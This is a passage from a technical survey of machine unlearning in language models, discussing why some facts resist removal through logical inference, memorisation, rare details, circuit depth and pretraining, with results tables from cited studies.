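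The remaining advantage may exist only because the model recalled those facts better to begin with. The reversal is more informative, because we would expect it if removal steps on overlapping targets reinforced one another. Shah and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They also reworded prompts to name more or fewer connected entities, and recall moved in the direction they expected. But naming more entities also gives the model more hints, so the change in recall may not be due to the connections alone.

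### Facts that follow from other facts

Even if a model can no longer state a fact, someone may be able to work it out from what remains. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an invented family:

- Target: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- Fact A: Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- Fact B: Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

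If a developer deletes only the target, a user can ask for A and B and conclude that Camila is Wyatt's parent. The paper calls this superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning requires that the target not follow from the remaining facts under a given set of rules. Formally, let K be the facts the model knew, U those it has lost, and R the rules. Let Ω(K without U, R) be the set of remaining facts and everything that follows from them under R. The method has deeply unlearned a target k if k is not in this set.

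In this family, deleting the target and either A or B is enough. Both choices are minimal, meaning that restoring any deleted fact would make the target available again. "Recall" is the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, using the set with the highest share. "Accuracy" is the share of facts outside that set that the model has kept. Suppose the model knows 12 facts, and a method deletes the target and one irrelevant fact. Recall is 1/2, because the model still has both A and B, and accuracy is 9/10, because it has kept 9 of the 10 facts outside the set.

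Wu, Yadav and colleagues tested this on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, connected by 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on the facts and tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time, with four methods. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best result was from gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, which kept 77% of the other facts when recall was at least 0.8. Gradient ascent could delete the target without much loss when it didn't have to delete anything else.

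The methods trained only against the target, so recall rose only when they happened to damage the right premises as well. These results therefore don't show that facts A and B are hard to remove. Some of the damage did affect related facts. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 in the two Llama models, they kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. A developer who knew the family tree could instead choose a minimal set and train against every fact in it, though for some targets this would mean removing more than ten facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) takes this approach, working backwards from the target to find which premises to remove.

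Real inferences are rarely as strict as the rules. Even the inference in the example would be uncertain for a real family, because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) therefore collects related facts from the unlearned model and uses a stronger language model to judge whether the target can be inferred from them. This is closer to what an attacker might do, but the result depends on the judge model's knowledge and reasoning.

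Facts can also be logically connected without being connected inside the network. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial facts with the structure "Mary works at Acme, Acme is in Springfield, Mary lives in Springfield". When they changed the first fact, the third almost never changed. The models had apparently stored Mary's home separately, although it followed from the other two facts. In another experiment, two attributes always had matching values. With one method, editing a single fact also changed the matching one about 90% of the time. But when the researchers trained all the weights to overwrite the first attribute for everyone, the second stayed almost completely intact.

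These models had only 31 million parameters and were near their capacity for storing facts, and the experiments replaced facts rather than deleting them. Still, the experiments show why a developer can't assume that removing one fact also removes the facts it implies. A model may both store an implied fact and be able to infer it from others, in which case the developer has to remove the stored fact and also prevent the inference.

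### Wanted knowledge lost with the target

Removing a fact can also damage other knowledge tied to it. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the forget set doesn't answer and that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly. They looked first at "adjacent" questions, built from keywords in the forget set. If the target is an instruction to mix two chemicals into a bomb, an adjacent question might be about mixing ingredients for a cake.

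They tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with biology papers as the forget set, and three other methods on Mistral-7B with 50 harmful questions and answers. Another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10, with 1 usually meaning incomplete text or gibberish. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | Adjacent questions, before | After | Replies graded 1, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
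|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs | 7.3 | 2.3 | 75.2% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| Gradient ascent with irrelevant replies | 7.3 | 3.5 | 38.5% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| NPO with a retain loss | 7.3 | 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 7.8 | 4.5 | 45.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

These losses barely lower MMLU scores, partly because the test only requires the model to choose from given answers. On MT-Bench, which grades open-ended replies, the score of the model in the first row fell from 6.7 to 5.5.

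Ko and colleagues also trained another model to search for further questions that made each unlearned model fail. For RMU, 98.7% of the replies to these questions received the lowest grade. But they had kept only questions that had made the model fail completely during the search, so the figure shows that such questions exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The adjacent questions give a better idea of the damage near the target because they weren't selected by whether the unlearned model failed on them.

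These questions share keywords with the target text, and probably internal representations too, since RMU is designed to scramble the model's representations of that text. After RMU, the model couldn't coherently answer a harmless question about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

Ko and colleagues then tried to repair one of the Mistral models by training it on the questions it had failed. One version raised its average score on adjacent questions from 3.5 to 7.2, but harmful replies to the original target questions rose from none to 90%. Another raised the average to 7.5 with harmful replies at 10%, but a new search still found many other questions that the model failed. When they repeated unlearning with the failed questions in the retain set, harmful replies stayed at zero, but the model failed new questions after each round. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in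 Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar losses in models that handle both images and text.

### Hard to remove or only costly to remove?

A tie to wanted knowledge need not slow removal if the developer accepts any amount of damage. Ko and colleagues ran gradient ascent and NPO until harmful replies disappeared, and every run succeeded but damaged the model's answers to other questions. Most of the evidence on ties is of this kind, where the facts can be removed but other knowledge is damaged. But when resistance is measured at a fixed level of damage to wanted knowledge, a fact whose removal does more damage counts as more resistant. The associative memory shows how this damage turns into resistance.

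Suppose a developer wants to remove Milan's country and keep Turin's, and the two keys overlap by ρ = 0.7. A removal step that lowers the score of "Italy" by 1 for Milan also lowers it by 0.7 for Turin. To protect Turin, the developer adds enough ordinary training on Turin to raise its score by 0.7 again. This raises Milan's score by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the net effect on Milan is a fall of only 0.51. In general it is

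1 − ρ²

and removal takes 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many steps. That is about twice as many at an overlap of 0.7 and ten times as many at 0.95. Without protection, Milan's country disappears at full speed and Turin's is damaged. With protection, Turin's is safe and Milan's becomes hard to remove. If both are targets, however, each pass lowers both scores by 1.7, and the same overlap makes removal easier.

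When the developer wants to keep many facts, they can use only the part of Milan's key that is perpendicular to the keys of all those facts. If the network stores more facts than it has dimensions, Milan's key may have no such part, and some loss of the wanted facts is then unavoidable in this simplified memory. The size of the loss in a real model depends on the removal method and, as the experiment with separate sentences suggests, on how the model learned the facts.

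Logical ties create another kind of problem, which better training can't reduce. A model retrained without any text that names Camila as Wyatt's parent would fully meet the classical definition of unlearning. But if it still learned about the marriage and who Wyatt's father is, a user could work out that Camila is Wyatt's parent, so the model would fail the test for deep unlearning. To prevent that, the developer has to remove one of those two facts, even though someone may want to keep it. Which one to remove depends on what the model is for.

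## How strongly a passage or example was memorised

Another common explanation for why some knowledge resists fine-tuning is that the model has memorised it. Researchers use "memorised" in at least three senses, and a passage can fit one without fitting the others.

### Reciting a text, depending on it and knowing its content

A model has memorised a passage word for word if it can recite it. *Scrub It Out!* (2025), which studies models that write code, formally defines a string s as memorised if there is a prefix p such that p followed by s appears in the training data and s is the model's most likely continuation of p. Jang and colleagues measure memorisation by degree, as the share of a passage's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the text before each one.

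Counterfactual memorisation measures how much a model's performance on a passage depends on having trained on it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines it for a passage x as

memorisation of x = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

The researchers measure performance as the share of tokens a model predicts correctly. They estimate both averages by training many models on random subsets of the data, so that each passage is in the training data for only some of them. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses the same formula.

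A model may also know a fact regardless of how it is worded. Experimenters test this by asking questions that don't appear in the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies and found that a model can recite a text without being able to answer such questions about it.

Some invented numbers show how the definitions differ:

| Passage | Performance with it | Performance without it | Counterfactual memorisation |
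|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a software licence found in thousands of files | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| The only page that gives Teodora Vass's phone number | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| One of many pages that name the capital of France | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The model can recite the licence perfectly, but its counterfactual memorisation of this copy is zero because it would have learned the text from the other copies. Leaving every copy out of the training data would make a large difference. The model can't recite the page about France, but it can name the capital however the question is worded.

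### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) explains why a model may need to memorise training examples even if it is tested only on new ones. He counts a classifier as having memorised an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have otherwise.

Suppose a classifier learns to name birds from 10,000 photos, and each of 1,000 rare species has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the bird in any given photo. On average, about 368 of these species will appear exactly once in the training set. The classifier can name such a species later only if it learned the label from that one photo. If it doesn't learn these labels, it will misname the roughly 3.7% of new photos that show these 368 species, which it could have gotten right.

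Some one-off photos are mislabelled, or so unusual that nothing like them will appear again, and memorising those doesn't help the classifier label new photos. But with only one photo of each, the classifier can't distinguish them from rare species. If enough of the one-off photos show species that will appear again, memorising every one-off photo gives the highest accuracy.

The argument depends on how common such species are. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it's unclear how well the theory describes typical datasets. The argument doesn't show that a language model has to recite anything, but it does apply to isolated facts, since a model couldn't infer from a general pattern which instrument Vass plays. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization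 Through Composition* (2025) argues that the benefit of memorising may be broader, because a model can combine memorised rare examples in new ways.

Memorisation may also be necessary for accurate removal. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that use only the trained model and the examples to forget, as plain gradient ascent does. Suppose a simple model stores only the smallest positive example in its training data and uses it as a threshold. If that example must be deleted, the correct new threshold is the second smallest, which the model never stored. Two datasets can have the same smallest example and very different second ones, so no method limited to the model and the deleted example can be right for both.

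Radić and colleagues prove that, with n examples drawn from N possible values, a model that supports deleting up to m of them must store at least on the order of m × log(N/n) bits of information about the data, as long as m is no more than half of n. Ordinary training keeps about log(N/n) bits. For 1,000 examples and a million possible values, that is about 10 bits for ordinary training and on the order of 1,000 bits to allow 100 deletions. The result concerns simple learners and a guarantee that must hold for every dataset, so we can't use it to predict how well gradient ascent will work on a given language model. But it shows that memorising the data being kept can make removal more accurate.

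### Do memorised examples resist removal?

Zhao and colleagues tested how memorisation affects unlearning in image classifiers in 2024. They scored each training image for memorisation using Feldman's definition, and built three forget sets from the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 closest to 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest. The more memorised the images were, the less closely most unlearning methods matched a network retrained without them.

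Strongly memorised images are harder to unlearn partly because of how memorisation is defined. When images are barely memorised, a network retrained without them gives nearly the same answers on them as the original, so the original already scores well with no changes. When images are strongly memorised, the original network is right about them and the retrained one gets most of them wrong, so an unlearning method has to change many more answers.

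Several methods substantially lowered accuracy on strongly memorised images, so these weren't especially resistant in the everyday sense. Accuracy on the least memorised images often stayed very high, because the network could infer their labels from other images. These images would be the hard ones if the goal were to make the network fail. Methods that train the network on wrong labels did better on strongly memorised images than on weakly memorised ones. They push accuracy far down, which is appropriate for strongly memorised images but excessive for weakly memorised ones.

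Zhao and colleagues then combined 1,000 images from each of the three groups into one forget set. The best single method, further training on the retained images, scored 0.849 out of 1 for matching the retrained network. Applying it to the groups one after another raised the score to 0.937. Choosing a different treatment for each group, including none for the least memorised images, raised it to 0.965. Splitting the images at random instead lowered the best method's score to 0.712, so the gain came from grouping by memorisation.

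Jang and colleagues had already found in 2022 that how much removal harms a language model depends heavily on the kind of text removed. They took passages that GPT-Neo, an open model, could easily recite, and ran gradient ascent for ten epochs on eight passages at a time. The table shows results for the 1.3-billion-parameter version. "Recited" is the average share of ten-token sequences in the model's continuation that match the original passage, and the last column is the drop in average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

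| Source of the passages | Recited before | Recited after | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron company emails | 77.3% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Software licences | 75.8% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Biomedical papers | 71.8% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Books | 70.2% | 0% | 1.9 |
| Web pages | 67.8% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Program code | 63.9% | 0.6% | 1.1 |
| Court opinions | 60.4% | 12.1% | 1.1 |
| Patent backgrounds | 59.4% | 0% | 4.5 |

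Removing the passages that the model recited best did the least damage, and removing those it recited worst did the most. Eight sources are too few to establish a trend, especially since the model could recite every passage easily from the start, but these results do not support the idea that stronger memorisation makes removal harder. Jang and colleagues suggest that the kind of text matters more, because removing structured text such as lists of emails and code did less damage than removing ordinary prose.

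The comparison between model sizes supports the same conclusion. The smallest GPT-Neo predicted 77% of the target tokens correctly and needed about 17 epochs to forget 32 passages. The largest predicted 93% and needed about 11, with less damage to its other abilities. However, models of different sizes differ in much more than memorisation, so the faster forgetting may have other causes.

Later papers disagree about whether strongly memorised examples are harder to remove. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that they should be, because they are often atypical, and a network learns atypical examples late, after many updates. Undoing those updates may take more steps and do more damage. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) reports that memorisation made removal easier in a two-layer image network trained on 50 examples. Adding noise to the images made the network memorise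 more, and its loss on the forget set then rose faster during removal. The paper argues that this happens because a network that memorises separate details settles in a less stable state, which further training can easily disturb.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) tested a language model on the invented authors from TOFU. "Grokking" is when a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. After gradient ascent on 50 examples, the model's extraction score was 0.344 for examples that showed signs of grokking and 0.518 for others. A higher score means the model can more easily be made to reproduce the answers. This suggests that merely memorised examples are harder to remove, but these are scores after removal, so some of the gap could have existed beforehand.

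Experiments on facts added by fine-tuning may also understate how hard removal is. *Hubble* (2025) inserted passages into the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model and trained a comparison model without them. None of the removal methods tested brought the model down to the comparison model's level on the target passages while preserving the rest. All of them also weakened the model's memory of inserted passages it was supposed to keep.

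### Random strings and ordinary sentences

The type of text seems to matter more than how strongly the model memorised it. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* by adding two kinds of target to the training data of a 220-million-parameter translation model. Some targets were strings of ten random letters and digits, which are out of distribution (unlike the rest of the data), and others were ordinary German and English sentence pairs. Different sets of 512 targets appeared once, ten times or a hundred times in training.

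The researchers then ran gradient ascent for a single pass over one set at a time. The pass over random strings hardly affected translation quality, but it removed the strings only partly. Their surprisal was still, on average, only about half that of random strings the model had never seen. Removing ordinary sentences was much faster, but translation quality fell quickly, even when the sentences had appeared just as often as the strings. The random strings were therefore harder to remove when measured by training steps, but easier when measured by the loss of wanted knowledge.

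Baluta and colleagues explain the damage by showing that the model also forgot similar training sentences that they hadn't targeted. Scores on the same measure hardly changed for similar sentences outside the training data. That second finding is weaker than it looks, because the measure ranks each sentence against other unseen sentences. If removal made all of them more surprising by the same amount, their ranks would stay the same. Among the ordinary sentences, removing those most surprising to a model trained without them did slightly less damage, which again suggests that unusual text is less damaging to remove.

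Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found a similar contrast with a different kind of removal. They trained small models on 20,000 simple children's stories and 100 further items that were each repeated 128 times. In one version the repeated items were ordinary stories, and in the other they included strings of random tokens. They then looked for the neurons most responsible for the repeated text and switched them off. With the better of two methods for finding those neurons, this removed the random strings effectively and did little damage to the model's general ability. It worked less well on the repeated stories, and with both methods it did more damage.

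They also prove, for a simplified linear network, that gradient training doesn't settle on a solution that stores memorised text separately from general features, even when such a solution exists. This is because gradient descent, starting from zero, changes the weight on each feature in proportion to how strongly the text activates it. Suppose a story activates two features: one that the model uses for all stories, with strength 3, and one unique to this story, with strength 1. The shared feature then supplies 3² / (3² + 1²), or 90%, of what the model learns about the story. For a random string that activates the shared feature with strength 1 and its own with strength 3, the shared feature supplies only 10%. Gradient ascent on the same text changes the weights in the same proportions, so it damages the shared feature much more when the target is a story than when it is a random string.

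Overlapping keys spread damage in the associative memory through the same process. That process also fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that training a model on random identifiers hardly disturbed its knowledge of real cities.

### Rare personal details

Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* that tests on randomly chosen examples miss outliers such as phone numbers with unusual area codes. By "minority" they mean any group of examples with a rare value, whether or not it concerns people's backgrounds. In their collection of Enron emails, the Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times and the Pennsylvania code 484 appears once.

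They fine-tuned models on these emails and removed 1% of them. In a second version, they first changed the area codes in those emails to 484 and left everything else the same. They then measured how well an attacker could distinguish the removed emails from emails the model had never seen:

leakage = (attacker's score on the unlearned model − score on a retrained model) / score on a retrained model

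A value of zero means the attacker does no better than with a model that never trained on the emails. In most cases, leakage was at least 20% higher for the emails with the rare code. Wei and colleagues conclude that standard tests underestimate the risk to minorities.

However, the difference existed before removal. In GPT-2, a small older model, leakage on one attack started at 0.190 for the original emails and 0.283 for the altered ones. Gradient ascent cut both by about half, to 0.089 and 0.140. It cut leakage by about 63%, from 0.340 to 0.127, for a separate set of real emails with rare codes. The results for Llama-2-7B were less consistent. One method that also trains on retained emails cut leakage by a third for the altered emails and hardly at all for the originals.

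The model therefore remembered rare details more strongly and kept more of that memory after the same amount of removal. This is a privacy problem, but it doesn't show that each step of removal works less well on rare details than on common ones. Wei and colleagues didn't compare how much wanted knowledge was lost in the two kinds of removal, so their results don't conflict with the finding that random strings can be removed with little loss of wanted knowledge.

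### Why both common facts and outliers seem hard to remove

Krishnan and colleagues found that frequent facts were harder to remove, while Zhao and colleagues found the same for strongly memorised images, which are often atypical. The formula for counterfactual memorisation helps explain how both findings can be right. Its first term, the model's performance on an example when trained with it, measures how strongly the model has learned the example. Its second term, performance when trained without it, measures how much the rest of the data supports the example. The formula doesn't include how much wanted knowledge is lost during removal, so this has to be measured separately.

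| Target | Strength | Support from other data | Retention cost | Why it can seem hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string, repeated 100 times | High | None | Low | It takes more removal steps |
| Ordinary story, repeated 128 times | High | Similar language, but not the exact text | High | Removal damages general language ability |
| Fact stated in thousands of texts | High | Strong, if only one text is removed | Often high | The model can still get it right without any one text |
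| Email with a rare detail | Fairly high | Little | Not measured | The model starts far from a retrained one |

For example, suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove its report of a famous election. If the goal is to match a model retrained without the report, the developer has little to change, because that model would still give the right winner. Removing the knowledge of who won is harder, because removing the report achieves almost nothing and the developer has to suppress a fact that thousands of other texts support.

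The two aims are nearly the same for a phone number that appears on only one page. A model retrained without that page would contain no information about the number, so the developer has to remove almost everything the current model has learned about it. That is a large change, but it may do little damage because few other texts depend on the number.

Repetition makes a model memorise a target more strongly in all of these cases, but it only adds support if some copies remain in the data. If the forget set contains every copy of a random string, nothing else in the data supports it, however often it appeared. A widely published article still has support after one copy is deleted, because the other copies remain. Studies that describe both targets as "frequent" can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how hard they are to remove.

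### Measuring depth inside the network

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, test whether hard-to-remove facts are literally "deeply" embedded, as people sometimes say. They look at a fact's circuit, the set of connections between parts of the network that most affect its answer. They find the circuit by estimating how much the answer would change if they altered the signal along each connection, and record it as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each connection in the circuit.

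Next, they need one reference circuit for easy examples and one for hard ones. They run an unlearning method and search for examples with especially high loss afterwards, which the model has forgotten, and examples with especially low loss, which it has kept. They repeat this five times with different random seeds, keep the examples chosen every time, and find both groups' circuits in the original model. If s_E is the similarity of a fact's circuit to the easy reference and s_H is its similarity to the hard one, then

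difficulty = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

The score runs from 0 for a circuit identical to the easy reference to 1 for one identical to the hard reference. A fact whose circuit has a similarity of 0.8 to the easy reference and 0.6 to the hard one scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33, and should be fairly easy to remove.

Cheng and colleagues used the scores to choose easy and hard forget sets from TOFU and compared them with the benchmark's default set. The table shows averages over four unlearning methods. A higher removal score means the model's answers overlap less with the correct ones.

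| Forget set | Removal score | Retained facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 22.0 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Easy | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| Default | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Hard | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |

The removal score was 14.1 points lower for the hard set than for the default set, and 3.3 points higher for the easy set. With the hard set, the models forgot less of the target and also lost more of the knowledge they were meant to keep. The hard facts were therefore harder to remove by the strictest measure, resistance at a given loss of that knowledge. All four methods scored 10 to 18 points lower on the hard set than on the default set, but their gains on the easy set ranged from 0.3 to 7 points.

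The hard circuits tended to be deeper. The connection from the input to the first feed-forward layer appeared in 72% of easy circuits and 53% of hard ones, while a direct connection from a middle layer to the output appeared in 20% of easy circuits and 36% of hard ones. These are only correlations. To show that depth causes resistance, researchers would have to change which connections a fact uses and test whether this makes the fact easier to remove.

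The main objection to the score is that removal outcomes determine its reference circuits. The score measures how closely a fact resembles examples that have already survived unlearning, so it could predict survival even if depth had nothing to do with it. For example, the survivors might be facts that the model had learned better, which could leave some trace in their circuits. The paper presents the score as a prediction made before unlearning, which is true for a new fact, but building the references requires running unlearning several times.

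Cheng and colleagues partly answer this objection. When they rebuilt the references with a different unlearning method, the new scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the old ones, so the score doesn't just reflect the quirks of one method. It also had almost no correlation with text length. But it had a correlation of −0.27 with another difficulty score, which rates an example as strongly memorised, and therefore hard to remove, if small changes to the weights hardly affect its probability. At most one of the two scores can be a good guide to how hard these facts are to remove.

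A stricter test would build the references from one set of facts and predict removal on a separate set. It would also check whether the circuits improve on predictions made from the model's confidence in each answer before unlearning. Facts from pretraining would be especially useful, because the models learned all the TOFU facts in the same round of fine-tuning.

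## Facts learned in pretraining and facts added later

Many unlearning experiments first teach a model new facts by fine-tuning and then remove some of them, as TOFU does with facts about invented authors. *PreUnlearn* (2026) contrasts benchmarks of this kind, including MUSE, with others such as WMDP, where the model learned the targets in pretraining. Chew and colleagues list eight earlier benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and six of them use facts added by fine-tuning. *ConceptGuard* (2026) also fine-tunes a model on both the facts to remove and the facts to keep before removing anything.

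Much of the evidence on knowledge that resists fine-tuning therefore concerns facts added after pretraining, including the results of Wu and colleagues on wording, Skow and colleagues on languages, and Cheng and colleagues on circuits. But models learn most of what they know in pretraining. If added facts are much easier to remove, a method that works on TOFU may fail on the knowledge developers most want to remove.

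### Matched real and invented targets

Chew and colleagues compared the two kinds of knowledge directly with their benchmark, GEMMU. They paired real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones such as the "Scarlet Whispers Abbey". They fine-tuned two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on the invented people and places. They then ran NPO with the same settings on each set and asked the models about pictures of the targets after every epoch.

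In both models, performance on the invented targets collapsed within the first epoch, while on the real ones it declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller on average across eight methods, because some hardly removed anything and others ruined the model.

This comparison measures speed, not how much wanted knowledge the model loses. NPO was also a poor method for the real targets. Even with tuned settings, it lowered Qwen's average score on them from 73 to 36, and Qwen's score on the real concepts the model was meant to keep from 71 to 35. NPO ranked last of nine methods for both models.

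Using the same settings for real and invented landmarks allows a fair comparison of speed, but not of how much other knowledge the model loses. Chew and colleagues show that changing the learning rate shared by two methods can change which one looks better. Similarly, a learning rate that suits real landmarks may be needlessly high for invented ones.

They also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, both to teach the invented facts and to remove facts. They acknowledge that training all the weights may give different results.

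In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) removed 50 invented people whom LLaVA-v1.5-13B had learned about in fine-tuning, and its score on MMBench, a test of general ability with images, fell by at most about 10%. When they removed 20 real celebrities, it fell by more than 90%. However, they mention using LoRA only for the invented people, so they may have changed many more weights when removing the celebrities. Removing added facts can also badly damage a model. When they removed the same 50 invented people in five batches of ten, the model lost almost all its general ability.

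### The proposition on retention cost

Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that pretrained knowledge costs more to remove. Let θ₀ be the model's weights after pretraining and θᵤ its weights after removal. One score, s_target, measures how well the model knows the target, and another, s_heldout, measures how well it knows other things. Removal succeeds if s_target falls to a threshold τ or below. Then

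required forgetting: γ = s_target(θ₀) − τ

retention cost = s_heldout(θ₀) − s_heldout(θᵤ)

The proposition has two parts. If the model learned the target in fine-tuning, a developer can remove it at zero retention cost by going back to θ₀. If the model learned it in pretraining, then under certain assumptions

retention cost ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − εγ/K > 0

The constants K, ε and μ come from three assumptions about what happens when the weights move a distance r from θ₀:

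- The target score changes by at most K per unit of distance. Successful removal therefore requires r to be at least γ/K.
- The model is already close to its best on the other knowledge, so to a first approximation a move can improve that score by at most εr.
- Every move, in whatever direction, also lowers that score by at least μr²/2.

Together, the last two assumptions imply that the loss increases by at least μr²/2 − εr. Substituting the smallest possible distance, r = γ/K, gives the bound. The proof also requires ε to be less than μγ/(2K), so that μr²/2 exceeds εr at that distance.

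With the invented values K = 1, μ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, lowering the target score by 0.4 causes damage of at least 0.25 × 0.16 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Lowering it by 0.8 causes at least 0.25 × 0.64 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.12, so doubling the forgetting multiplies the minimum damage by six. If the required forgetting is 0.2 or less, the proposition doesn't rule out forgetting without damage.

The proposition depends mostly on the third assumption, which Chew and colleagues admit is strong. It implies that the developer can't change the weights in any direction without harming other knowledge. In the associative memory, this is false whenever Milan's key has a part perpendicular to the keys of all the wanted facts, because the developer can use that part to remove Milan's country without harming those facts. The proposition thus assumes that the target is thoroughly entangled with other knowledge and calculates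 the resulting harm. None of the three assumptions refers to when the model learned the fact.

Some of GEMMU's results don't fit the bound. SCRUB trains a model to imitate a frozen copy of itself on retained examples and to depart from it on the targets. It lowered Qwen's average score on real targets from 73 to 16, but raised its average on the real concepts to keep from 71 to 75. If the second average is the held-out score, the proposition rules out this rise. Qwen probably got better at the question formats by practising on retained examples. If so, it wasn't close to its best beforehand, and the second assumption fails. The improvement could also hide a real loss of knowledge.

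A fact added in fine-tuning can be removed without harming what the model knew before, because a developer can restore the earlier weights. This doesn't show that gradient ascent or NPO would recover those weights. Restoring them also erases everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. In TOFU, that would remove all 200 authors, including those the model should keep. The same problem arises in *ConceptGuard* and with GEMMU's invented people and landmarks.

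A developer could remove a pretrained fact by restoring a checkpoint from before the model first encountered it, but would lose everything the model had learned since. By this argument, the difference between pretrained facts and facts added later is how much else the model learned with or after them.

### Practising known facts before removing them

Borisiuk and colleagues studied the same question in language models with DUAL, the benchmark from *Anatomy of Unlearning*. Its 28,600 real facts were chosen because Llama 3.1 8B could already give roughly the right answer. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on all of these facts, then removed either the 482 most popular or the 482 least popular facts about cities from both the copy and the original. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia links for a fact's subject and answer. The table shows the results for NPO, scored by word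 overlap with the correct answer.

| Targets | Model | Targets, before | Targets, after | Retained, before | Retained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Original | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Rare | Fine-tuned first | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Popular | Original | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Popular | Fine-tuned first | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

For rare facts, removal was clearly more selective after fine-tuning. The two models ended with similar scores on the targeted facts, but the fine-tuned one lost less of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Its results also changed more smoothly with the learning rate, which makes it easier to choose a rate.

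The original model's score on popular facts rose during removal, but when another language model judged whether the answers were correct, accuracy on the popular facts targeted for removal fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The score more likely rose because the form of the answers changed. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest instead that the removal acted as further training on those facts.

Borisiuk and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the forget data before unlearning leads to 10–50% higher retention. But they also fine-tuned on the retained facts, so some of the benefit may come from that extra training. And because the model had already learned most of the targets in pretraining, DUAL compares pretrained facts with the same facts after more training, rather than with new facts.

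Removal seems to have done more than reverse the fine-tuning, because scores fell well below the original model's level. On rare facts, they fell from 0.99 to 0.43, whereas the original model had scored 0.69. Training in the question format that the researchers later used for removal may have made the old knowledge easier to suppress in that format, but they didn't test this.

The benefit also depends on the model and the method. In Gemma 7B, gradient difference lowered the original model's score on popular facts from 0.70 to 0.14, but it also heavily damaged the facts meant to be retained. It lowered the fine-tuned model's score only from 0.99 to 0.97. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) found that basic unlearning methods seemed to work better on fine-tuned knowledge, while editing methods, which are designed to change individual facts, seemed to work better on pretrained knowledge.

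### How easily new facts disappear

Facts added by fine-tuning can disappear even when nobody tries to remove them. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, trained Llama-3-8B on sets of 2,000 new facts until it got every one right, then trained it on other material. The table shows how many of the 2,000 facts the model still got right, averaged over several datasets of each kind.

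| Facts learned first | After training on other new facts | After training on chat, code or maths |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings paired with random strings | 13.5% | 38.9% |
| Facts about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 47.0% | 58.4% |
| Quiz facts (TriviaQA) | 39.8% | 57.9% |

On average, training on other new facts caused the greatest loss of the quiz facts, as Kaplan and colleagues' work on interference would suggest. But the results varied widely. Training on one set of school maths problems left only 9.4% of the quiz facts, while Mistral-7B kept about 83% of them after learning other new facts.

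These losses make benchmarks with added facts harder to interpret. The survey *SoK* (2025) points out that a lower score on the forget set may be partly due to ordinary forgetting, which almost any further training could have caused. Researchers could check this by training a second copy of the fine-tuned model on unrelated text for the same number of steps.

In TOFU, training meant to protect the retained facts could also restore some of the facts targeted for removal. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), the authors to keep and the authors to forget share accidental patterns, so a model trained only on the authors to keep may learn something about the others.

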